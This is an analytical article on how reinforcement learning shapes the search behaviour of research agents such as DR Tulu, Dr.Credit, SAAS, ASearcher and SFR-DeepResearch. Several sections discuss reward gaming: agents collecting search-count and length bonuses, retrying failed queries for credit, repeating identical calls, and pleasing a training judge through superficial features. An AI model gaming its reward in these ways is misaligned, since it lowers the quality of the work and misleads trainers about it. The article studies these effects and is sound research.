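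Another comparison tests a direct reward for thoroughness. The trainers replaced the question-specific criteria with a single general rubric, under which a report should cover its content "as comprehensively as possible", discuss every section thoroughly, contain few factual errors and stay on topic. After 500 steps the average score fell from 55.0 to 53.9, whereas training with question-specific criteria based on search results raised it to 56.7. With the general rubric, the score rose by 7.2 points on ScholarQA-CS2 but fell on the other three benchmarks, including by 5.3 points on DeepResearch Bench.

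All the training questions in that comparison came from a scientific research assistant, which may be why scores rose most on the scientific literature benchmark. Still, training with the question-specific rubric used the same questions and did better on every benchmark. Asking for comprehensiveness in general terms was a poor way to get good reports. Shao and colleagues don't give the lengths of the reports it produced, so we can't tell whether they became longer as they got worse.

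### How much the agent searched

During training, the average number of tool calls fell at first, then rose slowly, and began to fall again after thousands of steps. Output length followed a similar pattern. Shao and colleagues suggest that the agent first dropped unsuccessful behaviour copied from GPT-5 and then explored new strategies. They think the late decline may reflect the limits on tool calls and output length.

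The measure of length includes the text returned by the tools, so each successful search lengthens the output even if the final report stays the same. We therefore can't tell from the curves whether the reports grew. In a separate test on ScholarQA-CS2, an earlier release of DR Tulu produced answers of about 1,900 tokens (pieces of words) with 36 citations. OpenAI's agent produced about 6,400 tokens and 80 citations, and scored lower. DR Tulu evidently didn't need extremely long answers to score well, but without knowing how long its answers were before reinforcement learning, we can't tell whether training lengthened them.

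Shao and colleagues say that DR Tulu makes three or four tool calls on average during training. On ScholarQA-CS2 it averaged 4.3 calls, while Tongyi DeepResearch, a larger open agent, averaged 23 and scored far lower. The reward did not penalize extra searches, so it may seem odd that DR Tulu stopped so early.

GPT-5's example is one likely reason. Another may be that each attempt in training could contain at most 16,384 tokens. If retrieved pages counted towards that limit, as the measure of length suggests, every search left less room for the report, and an agent that searched too long risked running out before it answered. This would have discouraged long runs of searches.

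Further searches may also have had little left to find. The trainers capped the agent at 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 tool calls and measured its scores on the four benchmarks. Scores levelled off at a cap of around five, though the agent sometimes improved a little with up to ten. This is consistent with an agent that stops at about the right time, but the evidence is limited because an agent that normally makes three or four calls won't make fifteen just because it can. To measure what extra searches add, someone would have to make the agent do more of them.

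The clearest sign of extra searching came when Shao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-8B, without first training it on GPT-5's transcripts. This version made significantly more tool calls and earned a higher reward in training than the one first trained to imitate GPT-5, but it did much worse on the benchmarks.

Imitating GPT-5 can't explain the additional calls, and the search bonus can't directly explain any beyond the third. The agent may have learned to search more because doing so helped satisfy the training rubric, even though the resulting reports did worse by other standards. Shao and colleagues point out that the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, may have favored different qualities than the benchmark judges did. They also suggest that when all the reports are poor, a judge model may choose between them on superficial features.

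But this doesn't show that the extra calls caused either the higher reward or the weaker reports. Skipping the imitation stage also meant the agent never learned from GPT-5's examples of planning, citing and writing, which could have made its reports worse however much it searched. The announcement also says that early attempts to apply the method directly to a base model led to weak tool use, which makes the result harder to interpret. The trainers may have been describing different runs, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

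### When the search tool failed

During the main training run, the trainers accidentally ran out of credit several times with Serper, the service that supplied Google search results. Each time, the search tool returned errors until they paid for more. Shao and colleagues report that tool calls rose during these failures because the agent retried the failed calls.

A few retries are sensible, because many faults on the web last only a moment. The search bonus may also have encouraged them. It counts the queries the agent writes, so a failed query could apparently still earn credit, up to the usual limit of three. Shao and colleagues don't say how often the agent repeated the same query, whether it turned to its separate tool for scientific papers, or whether it retried less as a failure went on. The last detail would be especially useful, because an agent learning from its reward should gradually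 have stopped making calls that earned nothing, while one that couldn't recognise a hopeless search might have kept making them.

Because of these failures, some of the slow rise in tool calls during the middle of training may be retries. The training curves don't separate retries from successful searches.

On the other hand, the failures offer some evidence that search results were useful to the agent, because the reward fell when the results stopped arriving. If the agent had been searching only to collect the bonus, failed queries should have worked about as well as successful ones. The results were presumably helping it write reports that scored better. The agent still improved overall, and it did significantly better on the benchmarks at step 1,900 than at step 1,000, just before one of the failures.

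### Which explanations fit

Instrumental search fits DR Tulu best. The reward included a bonus for the first three searches, and reward fell when searches failed, which suggests that successful searches also helped the agent score well on its reports. But training may have strengthened a pattern that the agent had copied from GPT-5. Shao and colleagues didn't report a run without the search bonus, so the bonus's effect is unknown.

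There is no evidence that the agent wants more information. None of the experiments made it give up reward to search more. The version that skipped imitation came closest, because it searched more and did worse on benchmarks, but it earned a higher reward in training, so it wasn't sacrificing anything it had been trained to pursue.

The agent's normal behaviour shows little evidence of a stopping failure. It usually stopped well short of ten tool calls, and in the published example it recognised a gap in its evidence and decided it could answer anyway. The retries during the tool failures could be a stopping failure, but could equally be a reasonable response to an error.

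The trainers were concerned enough about inflated output to include penalties for padding in their method. To find out whether reinforcement learning still inflated the reports, one could compare the length of the final answers to the same questions before and after training, excluding retrieved text, and check whether the added sentences met any rubric criteria.

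## Dr.Credit: paying for new evidence, not only for the report

The judge model that scored DR Tulu's reports never saw the record of its searches, so its scores couldn't distinguish useful searches from useless ones. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Peking University, gave a judge model that record. It trained two copies of an agent with the same outcome reward, but one copy also earned credit during each attempt for finding evidence it didn't yet have. The comparison is a fairly direct test of whether an agent's searching follows its reward. With the extra credit, the agent's attempts became much shorter and its reports scored higher.

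### Two agents with one difference

Both agents began as Qwen3-8B, the same base model as DR Tulu. The trainers first had it imitate 1,505 research transcripts by GLM-5.2, another language model. They kept only transcripts with 4 to 18 research turns. A turn is one tool call, with the notes before it and the result after it. GLM-5.2 was instructed to gather enough evidence for the whole question and then stop. The two agents' instructions contain no rule about when to stop.

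The trainers then gave both copies 200 steps of reinforcement learning on the same 7,149 questions, with eight attempts per question. The copy trained by ordinary GRPO is the baseline, and the copy trained with the extra credit is called Dr.Credit, like the method. Each agent could take up to 20 turns, including the one for writing the report. A search could contain two queries, and a visit could open two pages.

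The questions and rubrics came from DeepRubric, a dataset that a separate team, Zhu, Wei and colleagues, built from trees of sub-questions. A typical tree has about 55 nodes. A language model picks around five of the most specific sub-questions and merges them into one research question with about seven criteria. About 58% of the criteria require particular facts and come with supporting documents. The rest require reasoning, such as a comparison.

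Zhu, Wei and colleagues tested these rubrics by falsifying three to five facts in each of 750 reports. The original report scored higher than the falsified one about 94% of the time, compared with 87% under rubrics that a model wrote after searching on the finished question. Precise criteria matter even more for Dr.Credit, because its trainers also use them to judge single pages. If a criterion only required a discussion of wildlife, almost any page about animals and street lamps might count as evidence.

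### What both agents earned for a report

The outcome reward was the same for both agents:

outcome reward = 0.70 × rubric + 0.05 × format + 0.05 × search count + 0.15 × citations + 0.05 × report length

The citation term measures whether the citations lead to pages the agent retrieved and whether those pages support its claims. An attempt that ends without a report receives no reward.

The search-count and length terms reward quantity directly. An agent earns more for each extra call, and for each extra stretch of text, until it reaches a cap. Zhu, Wang and colleagues don't state either cap. For the agent that Zhu, Wei and colleagues trained on their own data, the reward for tool calls stopped rising at six. (Their reward also included a tiny amount, at most 0.016, for citing up to six different sources.)

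If Dr.Credit also capped the bonus at six calls, each of those calls added 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.008, to the reward. Fully meeting one of seven equally weighted criteria added 0.70 ÷ 7, or 0.10, which is twelve times as much. The bonus therefore gave the model little incentive to search, though it could still matter when reports scored the same on everything else, because GRPO magnifies small differences within a group.

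Both agents had this incentive to make calls and write at length, so it can't explain why one of them came to search less.

### Credit for evidence the agent doesn't yet have

For each attempt, the software keeps a separate list of the evidence found so far for every criterion. When the agent opens a page, a judge model compares what the page adds with the list for each criterion and assigns one of three levels:

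- 0 if the page adds nothing new
- 0.2 if it adds something new but indirect, incomplete or secondary
- 0.5 if it adds new, direct evidence that largely meets a core requirement

The credit for a visit is the sum over all criteria, capped at 1. The software then adds the new points to the lists.

Suppose the agent researching street lamps first opens a neighbouring town's audit, which gives the measured energy saving and the price of each lamp. It then opens a newspaper article that repeats both figures, and finally a field study of insects around street lamps.

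| Visit | Energy saving | Payback time | Wildlife | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Town audit | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2. Newspaper article | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Insect study | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The audit earns only 0.2 for payback time because the agent still has to compare the price with the saving. The article would have earned 0.7 if the agent had read it first.

Under the judge's instructions, a second source on the same point can earn credit if it is materially stronger or gives a more precise figure, but a paraphrase or a repeated value counts as nothing new. Five articles repeating one manufacturer's figure would earn credit once, while an independent measurement could earn more.

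A search also receives the credit of any pages it returned that the agent later opens, plus 0.1 for each criterion supported by the short extracts shown for results the agent never opens. The total for a search can't exceed 1 either.

The training software converts these credits into advantages in much the same way as GRPO converts scores:

process advantage of a turn = (its credit − mean credit of all tool turns in the group) ÷ standard deviation of those credits

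It adds this to the outcome advantage of the whole attempt. The turn in which the agent writes its report gets only the outcome advantage.

A real group contains every tool turn from eight attempts. If the three visits above were the whole group, their process advantages would be:

| Visit | Counting earlier evidence | Ignoring earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Town audit | +1.02 | +0.71 |
| 2. Newspaper article | −1.36 | +0.71 |
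| 3. Insect study | +0.34 | −1.41 |

If the finished report had an outcome advantage of +1, the newspaper visit would end up at −0.36, so training would discourage it even though the report did well. Under ordinary GRPO, the same visit would get the full +1, as the ten useless searches did in the earlier street-lamp example.

The right-hand column shows what happens if the judge ignores earlier evidence. Training then favours the repeated article over the insect study, because the article covers two criteria and the study only one. Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained a version of the agent this way, and its average score on three benchmarks was 3.0 points lower than Dr.Credit's. Removing the process credit entirely lowered the average by 3.5 points, so most of the gain from that credit depended on limiting it to new evidence. They don't report how many turns the agent took when trained without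 the novelty rule, so we can't tell whether the rule also shortened the attempts.

The values 0.2 and 0.5 are somewhat arbitrary. Zhu, Wang and colleagues recalculated the credits for about 33,000 recorded turns using 1.0 instead of 0.5, and training would still have pushed in the same direction on 98.4% of them. However, they chose the settings they show from 53 combinations because those settings gave stable results, so other choices may matter more.

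### How a missing credit becomes a penalty

Dr.Credit penalizes useless searches by comparing each turn with the group's mean, as no term in its reward subtracts anything for them. A turn that earns nothing falls below the mean whenever any other turn in the group earns something, so its process advantage is negative. A turn that finds a little new evidence, but less than average, also has a negative process advantage.

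Writing the report has a process advantage of zero, so on process credit alone, another search is better than stopping only if it is expected to earn more than the group's average. This has the same effect as deducting that average from the credit for each search turn.

The coverage illustration shows how strong this effect could be. Each search there finds each missing item with probability 0.2, so the expected gains shrink with every search, starting at 0.200, 0.160, 0.128 and 0.102. Suppose the process credit equals the gain in coverage. Over ten searches the mean gain is 0.089, so the first four searches are above it and the last six below. If training shortened every attempt to four searches, the mean would rise to 0.148, and the third and fourth would fall below it. The mean that each gain is compared with rises as the agent drops its worst searches, so process credit alone could keep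 shortening attempts well past the point where a reader would want more.

The outcome reward, by contrast, discourages stopping too early, since an agent that does so misses criteria. Zhu, Wang and colleagues also trained a version whose research turns received only the process advantage, and its scores fell by 2.3 points on average. They don't say whether it searched too little, but it evidently needed the outcome reward to guide its research as well as its writing.

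*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes a similar method with an explicit penalty. Its step reward is the rise in a measure of the useful information the agent holds:

step reward = measure after the step − measure before it

These rewards add up to the measure at the end minus the measure at the start, however many steps the agent took. A repeated search doesn't change the total, so the trainers subtract a separate penalty for repetitive searches. If the agent answers before it has recorded any facts, they also penalise it and set its final reward to zero. Dr.Credit's only protection against stopping early is the lower score the report would earn.

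### Fewer turns and fewer visits

Dr.Credit averaged 13.2 turns per attempt during the first 40 steps of training and 7.8 during the last 40, a fall of about 41%. This drop alone doesn't show what the extra credit did, because the baseline might have shortened its attempts too. Zhu, Wang and colleagues plot the baseline's turns during training but give no numbers for them.

Other evidence suggests that the baseline continued to search more than Dr.Credit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues analysed transcripts from the 128 validation questions, which they had kept out of training. In those transcripts, the baseline made 668 page visits and Dr.Credit made 365. If the transcripts cover all 128 questions, the baseline averaged about 5.2 visits per question and Dr.Credit about 2.9.

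Training times also support this. Dr.Credit trained in 64 hours and the baseline in 75, even though scoring an attempt took about 23 seconds for Dr.Credit and 2 seconds for the baseline. Some of the saving came from updating the model, which took 13.9 hours for Dr.Credit and 17.1 for the baseline. That step doesn't use the judge model, so the baseline's attempts were presumably longer on average over the whole run.

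The fall in turns may overstate the fall in reading. One visit can open two pages, so an agent could halve its visits and still read as much. The process credit encourages agents to open pages together. It adds up everything new from each visit before comparing visits, so opening two useful pages at once usually earns a higher advantage than opening them separately. Zhu, Wang and colleagues don't report how many pages each agent opened.

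The baseline's visits were more repetitive than Dr.Credit's. The judge model scored the recorded visits twice, once with the lists of earlier evidence and once without. Among judgments that received the top level without the lists, 12.0% for Dr.Credit and 20.9% for the baseline fell to zero with them, because the agent already had the evidence.

These percentages come from 916 judgments for Dr.Credit and 2,342 for the baseline. Each judgment covers one visit and one criterion for which the agent already had evidence. Only judgments that started at the top level count towards the percentages, and several can come from the same visit, so the effective samples are smaller than they look. The baseline was also more likely to repeat itself because it read more. An agent has more to repeat by its sixth visit than by its third, even if it chooses pages just as carefully. Separating better choices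 from shorter attempts would require comparing the two agents' third visits with each other, then their fourth visits, and so on.

### Less evidence by the end, better reports

Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured how quickly each agent gathered evidence by adding up the credit for the pages and extracts it had seen, using one attempt per question. Dr.Credit's total averaged 2.94 after six turns, more than the baseline's 2.83 after eight. Dr.Credit stayed ahead through ten turns, but the baseline's total was slightly higher at twelve and fourteen.

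Some of the baseline's later searches were therefore useful. Dr.Credit found most of its evidence early and usually stopped, while the baseline searched for longer and eventually overtook it. The baseline's lead is small but probably real, because the measure favours Dr.Credit, which had trained on nearly the same scoring.

The extra evidence didn't produce better reports. In a separate test, Zhu, Wang and colleagues limited both agents to between 2 and 14 research turns and scored the reports they wrote. With eight turns, Dr.Credit scored 67.69. The baseline's best score at any limit was 66.41, with twelve turns.

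The 1.3-point difference could be partly luck, since it comes from one attempt at each of 128 questions, but Dr.Credit also scored higher at all seven limits. In the main evaluation, where both agents could take up to 20 turns, Dr.Credit scored 70.6 on the same questions and the baseline scored 67.4. Dr.Credit scored about three points less than that 70.6 with the eight-turn limit, so some of its longer attempts may have been worth the time.

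The judge model that marked these reports had also scored both agents during training. On three outside benchmarks with other judges, Dr.Credit still led, by 4.4 points on ResearchQA, 2.9 on DeepResearch Bench and 3.5 on ResearchRubrics, a set of open-ended tasks with criteria written by experts. Its better reports evidently didn't come only from learning the training judge's preferences.

The agent with slightly more evidence may have written worse reports because it ran out of room. The context holds 32,768 tokens, including everything the tools return and the report itself. A search can return up to 4,096 tokens, and a visit to two pages about the same, so eight results of the maximum size would fill the context. Most results are probably shorter, but an agent that keeps reading may leave itself too little space to write. Or the useful facts may be harder to pick out among repeated ones.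 Zhu, Wang and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

### Reports grew while searching shrank

Both agents' reports became longer during training. At the last five checks on the validation questions, one agent's reports averaged about 4,576 tokens and the other's about 4,900, a difference of only about 7%, while one agent made nearly twice as many visits as the other. The sentence that gives the two averages is ambiguous about which agent wrote the longer reports.

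This separation is unsurprising given the design of the rewards. The process credit applies only to turns with a tool call. Only the outcome reward shapes the report, and it was the same for both agents. It directly rewards length, and a longer report can also meet more criteria, so one would expect both agents to write more regardless of how their searching changed.

Dr.Credit wrote longer reports at the end of training than at the start, even though it took two-fifths fewer turns. A desire for more information therefore can't fully explain its longer reports. The extra text must have come from using more of what it found, or from saying more about it.

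The longer reports also met more of the criteria. The model that both agents started from scored 59.3 on the validation questions before reinforcement learning, and the agents scored 67.4 and 70.6 afterwards, so the added text was not necessarily padding. Deleting sentences from the reports and checking whether their rubric scores fell could show how much of that text was useful. Training another pair of agents without the length bonus would show how much of the growth in length the bonus caused.

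### What the fall in searching can show

Dr.Credit's shorter and less repetitive attempts look like instrumental search under a reward given only for new evidence. The extra credit is the most likely cause of the difference between the two agents, because they had the same starting point, data and outcome reward. However, the comparison appears to rest on a single training run of each agent.

But the comparison is much less informative about why the agents were searching. They could have copied the habit from GLM-5.2, wanted more information, or been unable to tell when to stop. Any of these would have produced turns without new evidence, and training would have discouraged all three.

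Training would have particularly disfavored a general taste for information, because the judge model gives credit only for evidence that helps to meet a criterion. If the agent opened a page on the history of sodium lamps, the visit would earn nothing, even if the agent learned a great deal from it. Training would reduce an inclination to read around the subject as readily as a habit of reopening the same article. But the inclination might survive in a weaker form and still show up on tasks unlike those in training.

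The agent also wasn't responding to an incentive it could see, since its instructions don't mention the process credit and it never saw the criteria. Telling the finished baseline that each search now carried a penalty would be a better test of its motives.

The baseline's heavier searching isn't evidence of a taste for information either. Its reward didn't penalize extra turns, so it had little reason to stop. If a crowded context made its reports worse, searching so much lowered its score, and continuing to search despite that is part of what a taste for information would look like. But ordinary GRPO could easily leave such a fault uncorrected, and a model that had failed to learn when to stop would behave the same way.

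Dr.Credit may have overcome a stopping failure by learning to recognise when it had enough evidence, or it may only have learned to stop after about eight turns. Its average of 7.8 turns is consistent with both explanations. If it learned to judge its evidence, it should search longer when the evidence is scattered over many pages, rather than take about eight turns on every question. Turn counts from the three outside benchmarks would help, since their questions differ from those in training, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues report only the scores.

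## Agents rewarded only for the right answer: searches that multiply in training

DR Tulu and both agents in the Dr.Credit experiment received a small reward for making tool calls, so some of their searching may have come from that bonus. Agents trained on questions with one short answer usually get no such bonus. Their reward depends on whether the answer is right, and a long report or source list earns them nothing. In several such training runs the number of searches still grew, in one to more than a hundred turns per question.

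### Attempts without a search disappear

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained small search agents by GRPO on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The reward was an F1 score, which measures how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the reference answer. The agents searched a copy of Wikipedia, received three documents per query and could search at most five times. Their instructions let them search as often as they wanted, or answer directly if they needed no more outside knowledge.

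Early in training, the agent answered some questions from memory. By step 50, it searched in nearly every attempt. The share of searches that Tang and colleagues classed as redundant rose throughout the run to nearly half.

Earlier experiments had found similar growth. *Search-R1* (2025), which introduced the agent of that name, reports that responses shrank for the first 100 steps as the model dropped filler words. Responses then grew longer, and the reward rose, as the model learned to search often. *ReSearch* (2025), which describes a similar method, found that the number of searches per attempt grew throughout training.

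If searching and reward rise together, the obvious explanation is that searching helps. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) tested this by changing the search engine. When the search engine returned random noise, the agent quickly learned to avoid searching. With BM25, an older keyword-matching method, the agent gradually made more searches. With E5, a stronger search model, it made a moderate number.

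So the agents' searching depended on getting useful results. Searching carried no penalty for the agent with the noisy engine, so it presumably searched less because irrelevant text led it to wrong answers. The increase with BM25 also makes sense, since a weak engine may need several queries to find what a good one finds in one. But the experiment can't rule out that the agents wanted information for its own sake, because random noise contains hardly any.

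### Counting redundant searches

Tang and colleagues describe redundant searches as those made after the agent has found sufficient evidence. Their formal definition instead counts a search as redundant when the model's own answer to the query agrees with the retrieved documents.

Suppose an agent needs the birthplace of a film's director. It searches for the director's name, which it already knew, and then for the birthplace, which it didn't. The search for the name counts as redundant, even though the agent didn't yet have enough evidence to answer the question. If the agent then looks up the birthplace again on another page, that search may not count as redundant, because it didn't know the birthplace from memory.

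The definition also counts every search that confirms a correct guess as redundant, even if the agent was unsure. An agent that is 60% sure of the director's name learns something when a page confirms it.

The figure of about half is also hard to reconcile with the paper's later tests. For agents that Tang and colleagues trained on the answer reward alone, between 13% and 16% of searches were redundant on average across seven sets of test questions. The share ranged from 10% to 18% on test questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which also supplied the training questions. The training curve may use a stricter measure or come from a different kind of run. The curve is better evidence that redundancy grew than that half of all searches were useless.

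### Searching for what the agent already knew

The agent also came to need search less. Tang and colleagues found that it could answer 12.7% of questions without the search tool at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300. In the final tests, agents trained on the answer reward alone still searched on every question they could have answered from memory, across all three base models and all seven test sets.

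Tang and colleagues conclude that the agents fail to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, which would be a stopping failure. But an agent that recognised those limits perfectly could have behaved the same way, because the reward did not penalise unnecessary searches.

Some of the searches may also have been worthwhile. In their main method, Tang and colleagues class a question as answerable without search if at least two of four attempts from memory are correct. If they used the same rule here, the agent might have been right only half the time on some of these questions without searching, and a search that raised its chances to, say, 80% would have been sensible.

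GRPO itself makes the habit hard to unlearn. After step 50, almost every attempt included a search, and a correct attempt without one would have earned no more reward than a correct attempt with five. The agent therefore had few examples of answering without a search and no incentive to do so, even though it could now answer more questions from memory.

### What a fixed penalty did

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward each time the agent searches. When Tang and colleagues tried this, the number of searches fell sharply, but accuracy was lower than with no penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250. They attribute the failure to the agent giving up searches it needed.

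They don't say how large the penalty was, and an excessive one would have this effect on any agent that responds to rewards. But the GRPO formula suggests that even a small penalty can do damage. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a hard question and gets them all wrong, and each search costs 0.05:

| Attempt | Searches | Score for the answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.34 |
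| 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.05 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | −0.15 | −1.34 |

Training strongly favours the attempt that guessed without searching, even though this kind of question might need more searches. A penalty of 0.005 would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Once the agent searches less, it fails on more questions, so more groups look like this one.

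This limits what the result shows about motive. The fall in accuracy looks like a stopping failure, in which a penalty on searching removes useful and useless searches together. But if the training update discouraged every search on hard questions, it would have removed the useful ones whatever the agent's reason for making them.

### Penalising only the excess

SAAS, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, first tries to find out how much searching each question needs. For every question, the current model makes four attempts without the search tool and four with it. The software then sorts the question into one of three groups:

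- If at least two of the attempts without search are right, the question needs no search, and each search costs 0.05.
- If none of those attempts is right but at least one with search is, the question needs search. The software finds the correct attempt with the fewest searches, and the others pay 0.05 for each search beyond that number.
- In all other cases, searching costs nothing.

The penalty applies only to attempts with a fully correct answer. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a question that needs search. Three are correct, after two, four and five searches, and the fourth is wrong after one. The correct attempts receive rewards of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.85. The wrong one receives 0, or a little more if its answer shares some words with the reference answer. If all four attempts are wrong, none is penalized, so guessing without a search gains nothing on hard questions.

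The trainers also delay the penalty until accuracy on validation questions stops improving. In the run they plot, the agent was averaging about two searches per question at that point. The average then fell below one, while the F1 score dipped slightly and recovered. When they applied the penalty from the start, final accuracy was 40.9% rather than 45.8%.

The table shows average accuracy and searches per question on the seven test sets. The rows marked "answer only" are for agents that Tang and colleagues trained with ordinary GRPO. Search-R1 is also trained mainly on whether its final answer is right.

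| Base model | Training | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 |
| | Answer only | 46.5% | 2.26 |
| | SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| | Answer only | 50.2% | 2.94 |
| | SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 |

SAAS was more accurate than Search-R1 at both sizes and made about 23% fewer searches. But both made few searches, so the difference is only about one search for every three questions. An agent that looks up a fact once or twice has little in common with one that reads for half an hour before writing a report.

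The answer-only agents searched much more than Search-R1, even though neither was rewarded for searching. With the larger base model, they made more than twice as many searches. Rewarding only the answer evidently doesn't determine how much an agent searches, and other details of training must matter a good deal.

The answer-only agents were also slightly more accurate than SAAS, so some of the searches that SAAS removed had been useful. For the larger model, the difference in accuracy varied with the type of question. On TriviaQA, whose questions usually depend on a single fact, searches fell from 2.26 to 0.56 and accuracy didn't change. On HotpotQA, searches fell from 3.02 to 0.96 and accuracy dropped from 57.6% to 53.6%.

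That loss is about what one would expect from an agent that weighs the benefit of each search against its penalty. On HotpotQA, each search that SAAS removed had been adding about 1.9 points of accuracy, or roughly 0.019 to the reward, which is less than the 0.05 penalty for making it. An agent that searched for its own satisfaction would probably have kept some searches even when they lowered its reward.

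There is also some evidence of a failure to stop searching. After training with SAAS, the larger model still searched on 46% of the questions it could answer from memory, although the training had penalized such searches. It may have been unable to tell which questions those were.

### Past a hundred turns

Tang and colleagues' agents could make at most five searches. In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that low limits prevent agents from learning to answer complex questions. They trained an agent, ASearcher, with a limit of 128 turns. They started from QwQ-32B, a model already trained to reason at length, and let it search the live web and open pages. A judge model scored only the agent's final answer.

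During training, the longest attempts passed 100 turns and 400,000 tokens of output. Accuracy also rose, by 15.0 points on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and by 22.4 points on xBench-DeepSearch, which tests web research.

The choice of training questions encouraged long searches, even though the agent was rewarded only for the right answer. Gao and colleagues filtered existing datasets to remove questions that a trained model could answer with one search or none. They also made new questions harder by hiding details, for example by replacing "Catskill Mountain Railroad" with "a historic mountain railway", so the agent had to work out which railway it was. In the second stage of training they kept only questions that needed at least five tool calls. At step 200 the agent was making up to about 40 calls, with peaks of 70, and the second stage seems to have begun around then. The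 later growth in calls may therefore be due as much to harder questions as to any change in how the agent approached a given question.

ASearcher also had more room to search than DR Tulu. It chose each action based on only the last 25,000 characters of a condensed history, so a long search couldn't use up the space needed for its answer.

Gao and colleagues then varied the minimum number of turns the trained agent had to take. Accuracy, averaged over three benchmarks, rose with the number of turns, so on average the agent had been stopping too early, even though its attempts looked excessively long. Shao and colleagues didn't report this test for DR Tulu.

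Individual attempts may still contain unnecessary searches, but these are hard to identify. In one published example, ASearcher found the right answer, "mice", and then took several more turns to check its earlier conclusions, which didn't change the answer. However, Gao and colleagues describe a question about how many medals China won at the 2012 Olympics, where some websites give 38 golds and others 39 because of later disqualifications for doping. An agent that stops at the first plausible number will sometimes be wrong, and it can't predict which checks will be unnecessary.

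### The same call again and again

In other runs, longer searches came with worse answers. In *SFR-DeepResearch*, Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce trained a research agent with eight billion parameters. In one run, its tool calls climbed rapidly while both its training reward and its score fell on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. They found that the agent was making identical calls over and over.

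Most of the training tasks were questions with checkable answers, but some asked for reports. A judge model graded the reports on qualities such as factual accuracy, writing and citations. Nguyen and colleagues do not name the amount of searching as one of these qualities, and the agent received no reward for individual steps.

They blame the way the training update treated long attempts. Every step of an attempt received the same advantage, and the software added up the steps of all attempts. An attempt with 40 steps therefore had eight times as much influence as one with five. With two right answers and two wrong ones, the sums look like this:

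| Attempt | Answer | Steps | Total without correction | Total with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 5 | +5 | +1 |
| 2 | Right | 40 | +40 | +1 |
| 3 | Wrong | 5 | −5 | −1 |
| 4 | Wrong | 40 | −40 | −1 |

Without a correction, training reinforces the actions in attempt 2 far more than those in attempt 1, even though both gave the right answer. If attempt 2 contains the same useless query 30 times, training reinforces it 30 times.

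The correction divides the advantage by the number of steps, T:

advantage of each step = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation × T)

Each attempt then has the same total influence, regardless of its length. With this change, the number of calls the agent made grew more slowly and its performance improved. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 9.9% before reinforcement learning to 13.2% after. Nguyen and colleagues also discarded attempts that ran out of room or ended in a malformed answer, and kept the balance of good and bad attempts within a set range.

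Their explanation accounts for long attempts that succeed, but is less convincing for those that fail. In the table, attempt 4 discourages long searches as strongly as attempt 2 encourages them. Nguyen and colleagues report that long failures became more common even when they received negative rewards, but the formula alone doesn't explain why. One possibility is that large negative updates disrupt the model without teaching it what to do instead.

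*Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) describes the same pattern of rising calls, falling reward and identical queries, but cites Nguyen and colleagues for it rather than reporting a second observation of the collapse. Its own experiment compares two ways of training Fathom-Search-4B, an agent with four billion parameters, both of which reward it mainly for right answers. Responses averaged 9,000 tokens with GRPO and 5,000 with RAPO, a modified version of GRPO. The agent trained with RAPO also scored higher on all four benchmarks in the comparison, including 39.0% against 33.8% on WebWalker, which requires finding answers within websites.

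Singh and colleagues attribute the longer GRPO responses to redundant tool calls, but they report only length for this comparison. Their version of GRPO already divided each attempt's contribution by its length, so long attempts couldn't have dominated the update in the way Nguyen and colleagues describe. ASearcher's training did the same, and its accuracy rose as its searches got longer. Excessive length must have at least one other cause.

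Singh and colleagues point out that GRPO can learn nothing from groups in which all the attempts succeed or all fail, and that the remaining groups may give an unstable signal. RAPO therefore drops questions the agent solves at least 90% of the time and gives more weight to the informative groups. If every attempt at a question fails, it replaces one with a saved success from earlier. Singh and colleagues say these saved successes also help to stop attempts from growing out of control.

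### Paying for different calls

RAPO kept responses short, but Singh and colleagues wanted the agent to search for longer when a question required it. In a second stage, they had GPT-4.1 label every tool call as new or redundant. An agent could check a claim on one further page, but additional checks of the same claim counted as redundant. A correct attempt then received, apart from a small reward for format,

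reward = 1 − share of redundant calls, but never less than 0.5

A wrong attempt could still earn up to 0.2 for new searches and up to 0.2 for new page visits, with redundant calls subtracted from each count. The search reward reached its maximum at eight net new searches, and the visit reward at sixteen net new visits. An agent that made one new search and then repeated it nine times would receive a search reward of −0.2.

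The average response grew from 5,500 tokens under the plain answer reward to 14,500, and scores rose on all four benchmarks, with the largest gain on WebWalker, from 43.2% to 50.0%. Credit for new evidence had shortened Dr.Credit's attempts, but Fathom-Search's reward for new calls came with much longer ones. The difference makes sense if the agents were responding to their rewards. Dr.Credit earned nothing for an unfamiliar page unless it helped to meet a criterion, whereas Fathom-Search could earn something for each new search even when its answer was wrong.

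The longer attempts therefore aren't evidence that the agent became more curious. Singh and colleagues describe the limits of eight and sixteen as controls that a trainer can raise or lower to make searches longer or shorter.

### What identical calls imply

An agent that wants information has no reason to make the same call 30 times. In the training runs at Salesforce, the software stored the results of each call and returned the stored text when the agent repeated it, so a repeated call returned nothing new, even if the page had changed. This is strong evidence that a desire for information didn't cause the repetition, though the same agent may have wanted information on other occasions.

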